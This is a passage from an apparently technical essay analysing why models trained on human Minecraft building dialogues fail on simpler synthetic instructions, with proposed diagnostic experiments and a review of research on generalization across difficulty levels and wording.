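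The limit can't be the main problem in the *BAP v2* results, because the GRU does worst on the random-block set, where each instruction concerns one block. It may have affected the GRU's results in Chaturvedi and colleagues' tests, where a solid cube takes 27 blocks. But the GRU never built a 3 × 3 square, which takes only nine. A tester can check for the limit's effect by counting the reference answers that are longer than the limit and the model outputs that stop exactly at it, then rerunning the test with a higher limit.

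Missing input is a more serious possibility for Nebula, which doesn't receive the Builder's pose. In their 2020 paper, Jayannavar and colleagues found that giving a model the Builder's perspective and past actions significantly improved its predictions. The generated games rely heavily on directions such as "left" and "behind", so leaving out the pose could hurt accuracy more there than on human games, where an existing pattern often makes the direction clear. The GRU receives the pose and still fails, so the missing pose can't be the whole explanation. One way to check is to add the pose to the input, as Jayannavar and colleagues later did with Llama. A quicker way is to give a person exactly what the model receives and see whether they can find the answer.

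The output format matters for Nebula, which writes its answer as text, but not for the GRU, which chooses from a fixed list of actions. Nebula's lines give a colour for placements but not for removals, such as "pick 3 2 1", so a scoring program that expected a colour in every line would reject correct removals. To check the program, the tester can put the reference answers into Nebula's format and score them, which should give exactly 100. The tester should also count unreadable and empty answers separately from wrong ones. Jayannavar and colleagues describe one human item on which Nebula produced no net actions and scored zero on every measure.

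Chance is harder to rule out, because the *BAP v2* tables give one score per model and no measure of spread. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of test items. The random-block set has 1,089 items, nearly all with a one-block answer, so F1 behaves much like accuracy. For a score of 12.4%, the standard error is about one percentage point, or somewhat more if mistakes cluster within games.

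Another part comes from training, since two runs of the same recipe rarely produce identical models. The two versions of *BAP v2* give a rough idea of how much this matters, because the earlier one tested the published Nebula and the later one a newly fine-tuned copy:

| Test set | Published Nebula | New copy |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 50.1 | 47.0 |
| Block-by-block | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| Whole-shape | 33.1 | 31.9 |
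| Random-block | 30.9 | 33.3 |

The scores differ by one to three points, and Nebula's lowest-scoring set switches between the whole-shape and random-block sets. Two models are too few to estimate the spread, and some of the difference may come from settings rather than chance. Differences of this size couldn't explain why the GRU scores 49 to 56 points below its matched-training scores, but they could easily explain why Nebula scores 2.5 points higher on the block-by-block set than on the human games. To measure the spread, a tester would train each model several times from different random starting points and resample whole games rather than single items, because the items in a game share a board and a history.

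## Finding the cause

The experiments by Jayannavar and colleagues show that models trained on human games do badly on simpler synthetic ones, but they don't isolate the cause. The human and synthetic games differ in wording, history, mix of requests and quality of recorded answers, so a low score on the synthetic games could come from any of these.

The failure has at least five possible causes. The human games may give a model too little practice at basic skills, or they may let it rely on cues that the synthetic games lack. The template sentences may be unfamiliar. Some of the recorded human answers are wrong or incomplete, and some models never receive information they need. Each cause needs a different fix, and more than one may be present.

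### Which part of the answer is wrong

Jayannavar and colleagues score an action's type, colour and cell separately, which helps identify what kind of mistake a model makes before we look for the cause. Type F1 compares only the numbers of placements and removals. Colour F1 also requires the right colours, but not the right cells. Location F1 compares the cells and ignores colour.

On the human games, the GRU baseline scores 65.2 for type, 62.4 for colour and 27.7 for location. Its overall F1 is 27.3, so when it finds the right cell, it nearly always has the right colour too. Nebula also scores lower on location than on colour, at 47.7 and 79.2. In one human game, the Architect asks for another red block, one below the last block and one to the left. Nebula places a single red block two cells below the last one and doesn't move left, so it gets full marks for type and colour but zero overall.

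A fourth measure, shape F1, shifts and rotates the model's answer to best fit the reference before scoring it. This raises the GRU's score from 27.3 to just 36.3, so a wrong starting point or direction accounts for only part of its errors.

Placement is therefore the weak skill on human games. Some of the difference is due to chance, since a model can guess one of six colours far more easily than one of 1,089 cells. But the network can learn to place blocks. After matched training, its overall F1 on the random-block set is 64.4, and its location F1 must be at least that high because an action counts as correct only if its cell is right.

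Jayannavar and colleagues report these component scores only for the human games, so we don't know whether models also fail at placement on the synthetic sets. Anyone with the models' saved answers could find out without retraining. High colour scores and low location scores would mean a model picked the right blocks but put them in the wrong places. The generated instructions usually state the colour, so low colour scores would suggest the model wasn't following the instruction at all. Low type scores would mean it placed or removed the wrong number of blocks.

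The random-block set allows a finer diagnosis, because nearly every answer is one block. Suppose the board holds two red blocks at different heights, the Builder has just placed a yellow block elsewhere, and the instruction is to put a blue block "to the right of the bottom-most red block". A wrong answer can be informative:

| Where the model puts the blue block | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| To the right of the other red block | It misread "bottom-most" |
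| On another side of the correct red block | It misread "right" or didn't use the Builder pose |
| Beside the yellow block | It followed the most recent action |
| Somewhere unrelated | It didn't connect the instruction to the board |

A few hundred such mistakes would show a pattern, though a single one proves little. The tester should leave out the first instruction of each game, because the scoring ignores where that block goes. If the games averaged eight turns, a network that got every first block right and everything else wrong would score 12.5, close to the human-only GRU's 12.4.

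### Too little practice at basic skills

The human games cover every feature of the synthetic ones, but some features may be too rare for a model to learn. A model's average score also depends on how often each kind of item appears.

Let x be a kind of item, and let e(x) be the share of those items that a model gets wrong. If p_human(x) and p_syn(x) are the shares of the human and synthetic games that consist of x, the expected error on the synthetic games is:

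E_syn = Σ p_syn(x) · e(x) = Σ p_human(x) · [p_syn(x) / p_human(x)] · e(x)

This is the error on the human games, with each kind of item reweighted by how many times as common it is in the synthetic games. It assumes that the model does equally well on a given kind of item in both sets of games. The ratio is undefined for any kind of item that never occurs in the human games, because p_human(x) is zero, and e(x) can't be estimated from those games.

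Here is an invented example with two kinds of item. In context-rich items, the earlier chat and the existing blocks help determine the answer. In bare spatial items, the model has only a phrase such as "behind the orange one".

| Invented figures | Error | Share of human games | Share of synthetic games | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-rich items | 0.3 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Bare spatial items | 0.8 | 10% | 90% | 9 |

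The error on human games is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. On synthetic games it is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75. The model is the same in both cases, and everything in the synthetic games also appears in the human games.

The same figures show how a skill can stay undertrained even though the training data includes it. If 10% of the 3,709 human training items were bare spatial ones, there would be about 371 of them, or about 14 for each of the 26 directions around a reference block if they were spread evenly. The developers would also have little reason to notice the problem, because halving the error on bare items from 0.8 to 0.4 would lower the error on human games by only 0.04, compared with 0.36 on the synthetic games.

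The GRU scores 12.4 on the random-block set, lower than on human items with an empty board (53.2) or on the other human items (24.2), so a different share of empty boards can't explain the low score. A changed mix of items could still explain it if dividing the human items more finely revealed a kind on which the network does much worse. Otherwise, the random-block games contain items with no human counterpart.

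Both are plausible. Jayannavar and colleagues compared the games one feature at a time. The human games have single-block requests, references to arbitrary blocks and disorderly structures, but all three may never occur together. The ratio fails for any combination that never occurs in the human games, even if each feature occurs separately.

The best evidence that training examples matter comes from a small intervention by Chaturvedi and colleagues, who added 259 of their one-line commands to Nebula's human training data, including 53 to place a block "not touching" an existing shape. Nebula's accuracy on the remaining "not touching" commands rose from 7.5% to 97.8%, while its accuracy on "touching" stayed above 93%. So the model could leave a gap between blocks but hadn't learned to do so when asked. A few examples weren't enough for harder shapes. With 36 small diamonds in training, Nebula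 built only 18% of the others correctly.

However, the added commands had the same wording as the test commands, so Nebula may have learned the phrase rather than practised the skill. A cleaner experiment would add no new sentences. A tester could label the human training items as context-rich or bare, then train one model with the bare items repeated until they made up, say, half of the training data. A second model would train with the same number of repeated items, chosen at random. If only the first model improved on the synthetic games, that would point to lack of practice as the cause, because neither model had seen a template.

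### Cues from context and habit

In the staircase item, a model can continue the line from the last two steps in the same colour without understanding "good repeat to make a third step". Training on recorded answers rewards this habit as much as understanding when both lead to the same block. The GRU's input also marks the cells that the Builder changed most recently, so the network can find the end of the line without using the chat.

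This would explain why the human-only GRU does better on the block-by-block set, where the next block usually goes near the last one, than on the random-block set. The two simulators form their sentences in much the same way, so wording is a less likely reason for the difference. However, the random-block games also contain removals and phrases like "the leftmost red block", which could also contribute to the difference.

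Chaturvedi and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier conversation. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on stretches of human play that run from one instruction to the next, including any questions and corrections in between. In 254 test items, this stretch was longer than the short window of chat that the GRU receives. The model's F1 on these items was 0.349 with the full stretch and 0.311 with the short window. The model therefore uses the extra context, which is often right because a correction may change what the Builder should build. This becomes a problem when the context overrides a clear instruction.

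Robotics researchers can check for this directly. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They gave each model the instruction for a different task in the same scene. If the model still completed the original task, it must have been relying on the image rather than the instruction. Nearly all of the success of one model, OpenVLA, depended on having the correct instruction.

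In Minecraft, the tester would keep the history, board and pose and change "left" to "right" in the final message. A model that puts the block in the same cell either way isn't using the direction word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models they had trained to rely on sentence patterns. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements of fact, in which each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, had its own sentence pattern. The models then completed familiar statements correctly 92–94% of the time. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, the models still gave the original answers 90–93% of the time.

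A model could get those answers by remembering only that Paris goes with France. But when Shaib and colleagues put the same facts into a sentence pattern used for another type of fact, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%. The models had learned to use a sentence's grammar as a clue to the answer. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was affected no less than the smallest.

Lack of practice and reliance on cues can both produce low scores on bare instructions, but the mistakes should differ. A model that hasn't practised "left of" should do about equally badly whatever happened earlier in the game. A model that follows recent actions should do well when they point to the correct cell and especially badly when they point elsewhere. To tell the two apart, a tester could put the same sentence, "put a yellow block to the left of the red block", into three games: one where a row of yellow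 blocks already leads to the correct cell, one where the row leads somewhere else, and one with no row.

Habits can also affect how many blocks a model places. Human Builders take an average of 4.3 actions per item, which may be why Nebula often placed several blocks when Chaturvedi and colleagues asked for "a block". On the random-block set, a model that placed four blocks instead of one would have an F1 of at most 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, even if one of them was correct. Counting the blocks in each answer would show whether a model places too many.

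### Failures between the simple sets

If the untidiness of human dialogue were the whole problem, a network trained on one clean, simple set should do well on the others. Jayannavar and colleagues trained the GRU on each synthetic set separately and tested it on all of them:

| GRU training games | Block-by-block | Whole-shape | Random-block | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-by-block | 83.9 | 12.9 | 44.9 | 6.3 |
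| Whole-shape | 11.3 | 75.4 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Random-block | 43.8 | 10.1 | 64.4 | 7.7 |

The network trained on whole shapes scores only 11.3 on the block-by-block set and 7.9 on the random-block set. The block-by-block and random-block networks score about 44 on each other's games, but only 10 to 13 on whole shapes. None of the three networks reaches 10 on the human games.

Transfer is therefore also poor between synthetic sets, and training on human data compares fairly well. The human-only GRU scores 19.1 on whole shapes, higher than either network trained on another synthetic set, and 35.2 on the block-by-block set, three times the whole-shape network's score. This small network seems to learn the kind of game it is trained on and little that carries over to another kind. We can't assume the same of Llama-3-8B, because Jayannavar and colleagues didn't train it on each synthetic set separately.

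The table also gives some idea of which differences matter. The block-by-block and random-block games are alike in request size, spatial relations and sentences, while the whole-shape games differ in all three. The smallest shape in the whole-shape games has three blocks, so the whole-shape network was never trained on a one-block answer. The random-block network was trained only on one-block answers. If it placed one correct block when asked for a three-block row, its F1 would be 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, or 50%. Answer length can therefore lower F1 a lot, but a score of 10.1 means that even single correct blocks were uncommon.

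A three-block row would make a good test of wording because it can be requested in the style of either set. "Place three red blocks to the left of the last block" is in the block-by-block style, and "add a three block long red line going to the left of you" is in the whole-shape style. If both instructions also specify the starting cell, the board, pose and correct answer can be identical. If the block-by-block network then built the row only when given the first instruction, the wording would have to be the cause.

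### Unfamiliar wording

A model may be able to place one block behind another but fail to recognise the request in the simulator's phrasing. Li and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in OpenVLA, which had learned ten robot tasks, each with one fixed instruction. The model succeeded in 85.6% of trials with the original wording and 47.6% with a paraphrase.

To check that the wording was responsible, the researchers continued training the model on the same demonstrations, once with the original instructions and once with paraphrased ones. After training on the original instructions, a paraphrase still lowered performance by 32 points. After training on paraphrased instructions, the drop disappeared, even for phrasings kept out of training, so extra training alone couldn't explain the improvement. The BAP experiments have no comparison in which only the wording differs.

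The size of the effect may not carry over to Minecraft. OpenVLA was trained on only one wording per task, while forty people typed the chat in the Minecraft games. Nebula also followed every one-line tower command correctly, so unfamiliar wording alone doesn't stop it from following simple requests.

Training on a single wording doesn't always make a model more sensitive to rewording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 language models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained each model with one fixed instruction, then tested it with ten others that meant the same thing. The spread of scores across the ten fell by 54–71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but didn't change reliably in the 8-billion-parameter model, which is about the size of Nebula.

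The two results may differ because the tasks depend on the instruction to different degrees. In Choi's task, the instruction is the same for every item and the answer depends on the query and the passage, so a model could ignore the instruction after training and still do well. In Minecraft, changing "left" to "right" usually changes the answer. Li and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Paraphrases lowered the success of two stronger robot models on only one of four groups of tasks, a group in which their success depended entirely on the instruction.

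Even large general-purpose models can be sensitive to phrasing. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested up to thirteen models on 100 tasks with requirements such as an exact word count, and varied only the wording of the requirement. The most disruptive phrasing reversed 24.1% of the pairwise rankings between models. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025), scores for 36 models also varied across six prompt templates, and no template clearly suited them all. A Minecraft test that uses a single set of templates could therefore give the wrong result about which of two models follows simple instructions better.

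The obvious way to test for a wording effect is to have people rewrite the synthetic instructions as they would type them in a game, while the board, pose and answer stay the same. If human-only models score much higher on the rewritten versions, the templates were a large part of the problem. If the scores hardly change, the difficulty lies elsewhere. If a language model does the rewriting, a human check is still worthwhile. One of Li and colleagues judged that 78 of their 240 paraphrases had changed the task, although a language model had approved all of them. (The main results held up when they used only the paraphrases that passed the human check.)

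### Mistakes in the human answers

About 38% of the original human test items had an unclear context or a wrong structure. If the training items have these faults at the same rate, around 1,400 of the 3,709 are affected.

A model that learns from these items may pick up bad habits. When the recorded answer to a request for a whole staircase is one block, the model learns to stop early. It also learns to guess from examples where the Builder guesses the size of a rectangle, and it may keep guessing even when an instruction is complete.

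But noisy answers can't by themselves explain the lower scores on the synthetic games, because they should also hurt a model on the cleaned human test set. The synthetic training games also contain no mistakes, yet networks trained on them transfer badly to one another's games.

Stopping early would also make recall lower than precision on the whole-shape set, because the models would build too little. Nebula tends to make the opposite mistake when asked for one block, adding extra ones. Precision and recall for the synthetic sets would help test for early stopping, but Jayannavar and colleagues report only F1.

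A program makes the synthetic games, so a tester can add the faults deliberately. For example, the simulator could cut some answers short and omit the size from some instructions, at about the rates found in the human games. The tester would then train the GRU on these games and test it on clean ones. If its block-by-block score fell from 83.9 to near the human-only score, noise would be enough to cause a failure of this size. If the score stayed around 80, noise would be a minor factor.

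The human training set could also be cleaned, but that takes much longer, and removing a quarter of the items would leave only about 2,750. The comparison would need a second model trained on 2,750 items chosen at random from the uncleaned set. Otherwise, the smaller training set could hide the benefit of cleaner answers.

### Missing input and causes that work together

Nebula has no access to the Builder pose, and we can estimate how much that costs. Take the second instruction of a random-block game. One block stands on the ground, away from the edges of the board, and the program picks the next cell at random from the 13 that share a face or an edge with it. One of those cells is directly on top. The other 12 are off to one side, so the right description depends on where the Builder is looking from. Without the pose, a phrase like "to the left" fits four cells equally well, provided that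 the Builder is equally likely to be on any side. The best possible expected accuracy is:

1/13 × 1 + 12/13 × 1/4 = 4/13 ≈ 31%

Nebula scores 33.3 on the random-block set. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first instruction of each game is easier and later ones vary. But they suggest that the missing pose alone could keep Nebula's score low, though not the GRU's.

A tester can check for this problem without changing the model. The meanings of "on top of" and "underneath" don't depend on the viewer's position, so if the missing pose is the main obstacle, Nebula should do much better on instructions that use these terms than on those that use "left", "right", "in front of" and "behind".

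One result seems to contradict this. When Jayannavar and colleagues added the pose to the input of a Llama trained only on human games, its scores on the synthetic sets changed by no more than 1.3 points. But the model may not have learned to use the pose, because it can often do without it in human games. A model needs both the information and enough practice using it, so supplying only one may make no visible difference.

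This makes it risky to test the causes one at a time. If a tester adds the pose and sees no improvement, then removes it and adds practice, both could look unimportant even though together they would solve much of the problem. The tester needs four models to find out: one with neither change, one with only the pose, one with only practice, and one with both.

If training on the synthetic games improves a model's results, the cause could be the spatial practice, the exposure to template wording or the error-free answers, because the games supply all three. To isolate the effect of wording, people could rewrite the instructions in some of the synthetic training games in their own words. A model trained on the human games and these rewritten ones would get the practice and the error-free answers without seeing the template wording. If it did well on new games with rewritten instructions but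 badly on the same games with template instructions, unfamiliar wording would be the remaining obstacle. If it did well on both, the human-only models probably lacked the practice or the error-free answers, and the experiment with deliberately damaged games could help show which.

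## Judging whether to expect the failure in other tasks

The Minecraft results alone can't show whether a model trained on difficult human examples in another field, such as customer-service chat or robot commands, will also fail on simple requests. This is because the synthetic games differ from the human games in both difficulty and wording. Their requests are simpler, and they are generated from a template instead of typed by people.

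| | Written by people | Written by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Complex requests | Human Minecraft games | |
| Simple requests | | Synthetic Minecraft games |

In this table, the Minecraft comparison changes both the difficulty and the style of writing. Most research on the question changes only the difficulty. Researchers divide one set of problems into easy and hard ones, train a model on one group and test it on the other, so the style stays roughly the same. Their results conflict, partly because they define "hard" differently.

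### Measuring difficulty from models' answers

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures difficulty without relying on anyone's opinion. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how hard each question is and how able each language model is from a table of the models' right and wrong answers.

They used the simplest version, the Rasch model. If θⱼ is the ability of model j and βᵢ is the difficulty of question i, the probability of a correct answer is:

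P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

In the Rasch model, a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If the model's ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower, the chance is 12%. When every model has answered every question, the fewer models get a question right, the higher its estimated difficulty.

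The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks, then sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models | Questions per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
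| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 |

In a check on Qwen3 models, which were not used to make the estimates, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

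The ratings were only weakly related to what people consider difficult. Kordi and colleagues compared them with human measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps in GSM8K, but neither pattern held in other datasets. The correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08 in MATH, and MMLU-Pro questions with longer answers tended to be rated slightly easier (−0.28).

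This makes the Minecraft failure less surprising. The synthetic games are simpler by human standards, since a person can find the spot "to the right of the bottom-most red block" at a glance. But if a task's difficulty for people is only loosely related to its difficulty for models, even in school science, a short building instruction may well be hard for a model.

### Training on one level at a time

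Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, that had already been trained to follow instructions. Each run went through the questions from a single bin five times. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned model on the other nine bins and compared its score with its score before fine-tuning.

The models improved most on bins close in difficulty to the one they had trained on, and less as the gap widened. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro bin, the largest model did well on nearby bins, but its results worsened quickly from the middle of the range upwards. After training on the hardest BBH bins, it scored lower on easy questions than it had before training. ARC scores hardly changed in either direction. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer and the Llama models almost none.

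The BBH result is the most similar to the Minecraft failure, because training on hard questions made a model worse at easy ones. But that model lost an ability it already had, whereas the GRU baseline learned the task from scratch, so it had no building skill to lose.

The design may also make hard-to-easy transfer look worse than it is. A model that already answers most questions in the easiest bin correctly can improve only slightly there but can get much worse. The training sets were also small. A MuSR bin contains about 76 questions, so five passes in batches of eight give fewer than 50 updates. Every run used the same random seed, so small gains and losses could be due to chance.

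Few people would deliberately train a model on one narrow band of difficulty. The human Minecraft games contain simple requests as well as complex ones, even if the simple ones are rare. Kordi and colleagues didn't test mixtures, so we can't tell from their results how many easy examples it takes to prevent the losses.

### Evidence that hard examples help

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of "easier". It has 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, programming and instruction following, and solving the hard question in each pair requires everything the easy one does and something more. In one pair, the easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard question is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two.

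They measured the probability that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right. If P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are its chances of solving the easy and hard questions in pair i on a single attempt, the consistency score is:

CS = Σ P(aᵢ) · P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

To find out what kind of training data helps, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Nebula's base model, on sets of 2,500 GSM8K problems. They varied the share of hard problems, those with more reasoning steps. Consistency generally rose with that share, although a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone.

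This looks like good news for anyone training on hard data, but consistency can rise while accuracy on easy questions falls. An invented example with two pairs shows how:

| | Pair 1: easy, hard | Pair 2: easy, hard | Accuracy on easy questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After training | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The model has become worse at the easy question in the second pair. Its consistency still rises because it now rarely solves the hard question in that pair, so the pair has little effect on the score. The experiment shows that, in pairs where the model solves the hard question, it solves a larger share of the easy questions after training on hard data. We would need its accuracy on all the easy questions to know whether it solves more of them overall.

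The boldest claim for training on hard examples comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers rather than by copying recorded ones. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

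Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right, as soon happens with easy problems, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Pikus and colleagues ranked the training problems by how often each model failed them before training, then trained on different tenths of the data. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points. In the second task, the model must track objects as people swap them.

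| Task and model | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | Easiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 29.5 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 39.4 | 34.9 | 8.3 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 37.3 | 36.2 | 14.9 |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3-4B | 13.6 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B | 22.4 | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Shuffled objects, Phi-4 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

On GSM8K, training on the hardest problems was only one to five points better than training on a random sample, so avoiding a training set of only easy problems matters more than picking the hardest ones. The advantage over a random sample is larger for the Qwen models on shuffled objects, but 10% of that training set is just 12 problems. The choice mattered less for Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, which gained 36.5 points on GSM8K from the easiest problems and 40.3 from the hardest. Presumably it still got some of its "easy" problems wrong and could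 learn from them.

These scores cover whole test sets, with no separate figure for easy problems. However, we can estimate a minimum for that figure from another of their experiments, which trained each model only on problems it had solved less than a quarter of the time. For Phi-4, these difficult problems made up 34.3% of the GSM8K training set. After this training, it scored 92% on the test set. If the test set has the same mix and Phi-4 solved all the difficult problems, the remaining 57.7 points must come from the other 65.7% of problems. Its accuracy on those was therefore at least 57.7 / 65.7 = 88%. The same calculation gives at least 73% for Qwen3-4B and 78% for Qwen3-8B.

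We can't tell from this whether accuracy on the easier problems went up or down, but it rules out a collapse like the one in Minecraft, where the GRU trained only on human data scored 12.4 on single-block instructions.

### Modest losses and the reverse case

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes a small experiment that tests transfer from easy problems to hard ones and the reverse. It uses competition problems from MATH, whose creators had labelled them from level 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They fine-tuned Llemma-7b, a language model for mathematics, on all the problems, only the easy ones or only the hard ones. They did this once with worked solutions from the PRM800K collection and once with solutions from MetaMath.

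The paper gives results for this experiment on the hard problems and on the full test set of 500. Readers can calculate the scores on the easy problems from these, because other results in the paper imply that about 238 of the 500 are easy.

| Training problems | PRM800K: easy test | PRM800K: hard test | MetaMath: easy test | MetaMath: hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.4 | 9.9 | 50.8 | 13.7 |
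| Easy only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 14.9 |
| Hard only | 24.4 | 13.0 | 47.1 | 15.3 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that language models have trouble generalising both from easy to hard problems and from hard to easy ones, but the losses are modest. On the full test set, the model trained on everything did slightly better than the easy-only and hard-only models. With PRM800K, the hard-only model solved about nine fewer easy problems than the easy-only model and about 19 fewer than the model trained on everything. With MetaMath, it did as well on easy problems as the easy-only model and solved about nine fewer than the model trained on everything. On hard problems, the easy-only model was less than one point behind the hard-only model with both PRM800K and MetaMath.

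Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied the reverse case in more depth. They wanted to know how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data instead. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions: one after training on easy data, one after training on hard data and one without training. If a model scores 50 without training, 59 after training on easy data and 60 after training on hard data, the SGR is (59 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 90%.

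Across ARC, GSM8K and two other question sets, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. For a set of science and mathematics questions, where easy meant high school and hard meant college, the estimate was 97%, plus or minus 59 points. Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty between the easy and hard data grew. On the college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

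Hase and colleagues also tested performance on easy questions and found no general rule. Training on hard examples worked better for easy questions in some benchmarks, while training on easy examples worked better in others.

In Hase and colleagues' main experiments, Llama-2-70b received only eight or ten worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. A few examples can't teach a model college chemistry, and Hase and colleagues suggest that they draw out knowledge the model already has, however difficult the examples are. If so, good transfer from easy to hard tasks, or from hard to easy, depends on the model already having the skill. Llama-3-8B's pretraining data presumably included a lot about science but very little about which cell lies to the left of another from a given viewpoint, so any ability to do this had to come from fine-tuning on the human games.

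### Why the results disagree

Four of these studies use GSM8K, but they define "hard" problems differently. Yang and colleagues and Hase and colleagues use the term for problems with many reasoning steps. Pikus and colleagues use it for problems that the model in question gets wrong, and Kordi and colleagues for problems that thousands of models get wrong. Reasoning steps and model failures correlate at only 0.49, so a model trained on long problems would have practised some that Kordi and colleagues class as easier.

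The two papers also use different baselines. Kordi and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues compare different training mixtures. Both papers could be right, because training on hard problems could lower a model's scores on easy ones below their level before fine-tuning and still do less damage than training on easy problems.

The score on a whole test set can also rise while accuracy on easy items falls. If easy items make up 20% of the test, a 10-point fall in accuracy on them lowers the overall score by 2 points. A 5-point gain on the other 80% raises it by 4, so the net change is a gain of 2 points and the training looks like a success.

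The training method explains some of the disagreement too. In the same appendix, Sun and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on hard problems alone did much worse than on easy problems or on all of them, which is the opposite of what Pikus and colleagues found. A likely reason is how far the hard problems were beyond the model. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is:

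1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance of mixed results is 99% when each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but only 15% when that chance is 2% or 98%, so a nearly impossible problem gives the model as little to learn from as a trivial one. When Pikus and colleagues trained models on the hardest tenth of GSM8K, 30–40% of the training steps still had mixed results. Sun and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on easy problems, solved only 12–15% of the hard ones, and many of the rest may have been beyond its ability. They used different algorithms from GRPO, but those also give a model little to learn from when every attempt fails.

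The argument about mixed results doesn't apply to the human-only Minecraft models, because they learned by copying recorded actions. A model trained this way still learns from an easy example if it is wrong or unsure about the answer. The fine-tuning experiments of Kordi, Sun and Yang are better evidence, and they suggest that training on hard data can somewhat reduce a model's accuracy on easy items. The largest loss that can be calculated from Sun and colleagues' results is about eight points. The human-only GRU scored 49 to 56 points below the same network with matched training, so a difference in difficulty alone probably can't explain the gap.

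### From human wording to templates

In the difficulty studies, the training and test questions come from the same source, so the wording stays roughly constant. The robot model OpenVLA succeeded far less often when researchers paraphrased its instructions, which is better evidence of what a change in wording can do by itself. RoBERTa's failures on template questions involve changes in both wording and difficulty, as in Minecraft, but they date from 2020, and RoBERTa is far weaker than today's language models.

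We can't tell from either result how much the wording will matter in a new task. That depends partly on what the model still has to do after it understands the request. Jayannavar and colleagues compare the Minecraft task with other tests of instruction following, and some of the differences affect the risk of failure.

In a typical navigation task, an agent following directions through a building chooses from about six actions at each step, whereas the Minecraft Builder chooses from 7,623. A model that captures only part of a plain instruction's meaning therefore still has a fair chance of taking the right navigation step, but it will almost certainly pick the wrong cell in Minecraft.

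Household tasks such as those in ALFRED, where an agent carries out chores in a simulated home, mostly involve objects that are already there. If someone says "pick up the mug", the mug's presence narrows down where the agent should act. To place a new block in Minecraft, the model has to choose an empty location, and without an existing pattern to follow, it must do so from the words alone. A short instruction can therefore be harder than a long conversation about a half-finished staircase, where the existing steps suggest where the next block goes.

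IGLU, a building task modelled on the Minecraft one, uses "north" and "south" instead of "left" and "right". A model doesn't need the Builder pose to follow these directions, so lacking the pose can't make it fail. IGLU also consists mostly of single instructions with no earlier conversation, so a model has fewer cues to rely on in training.

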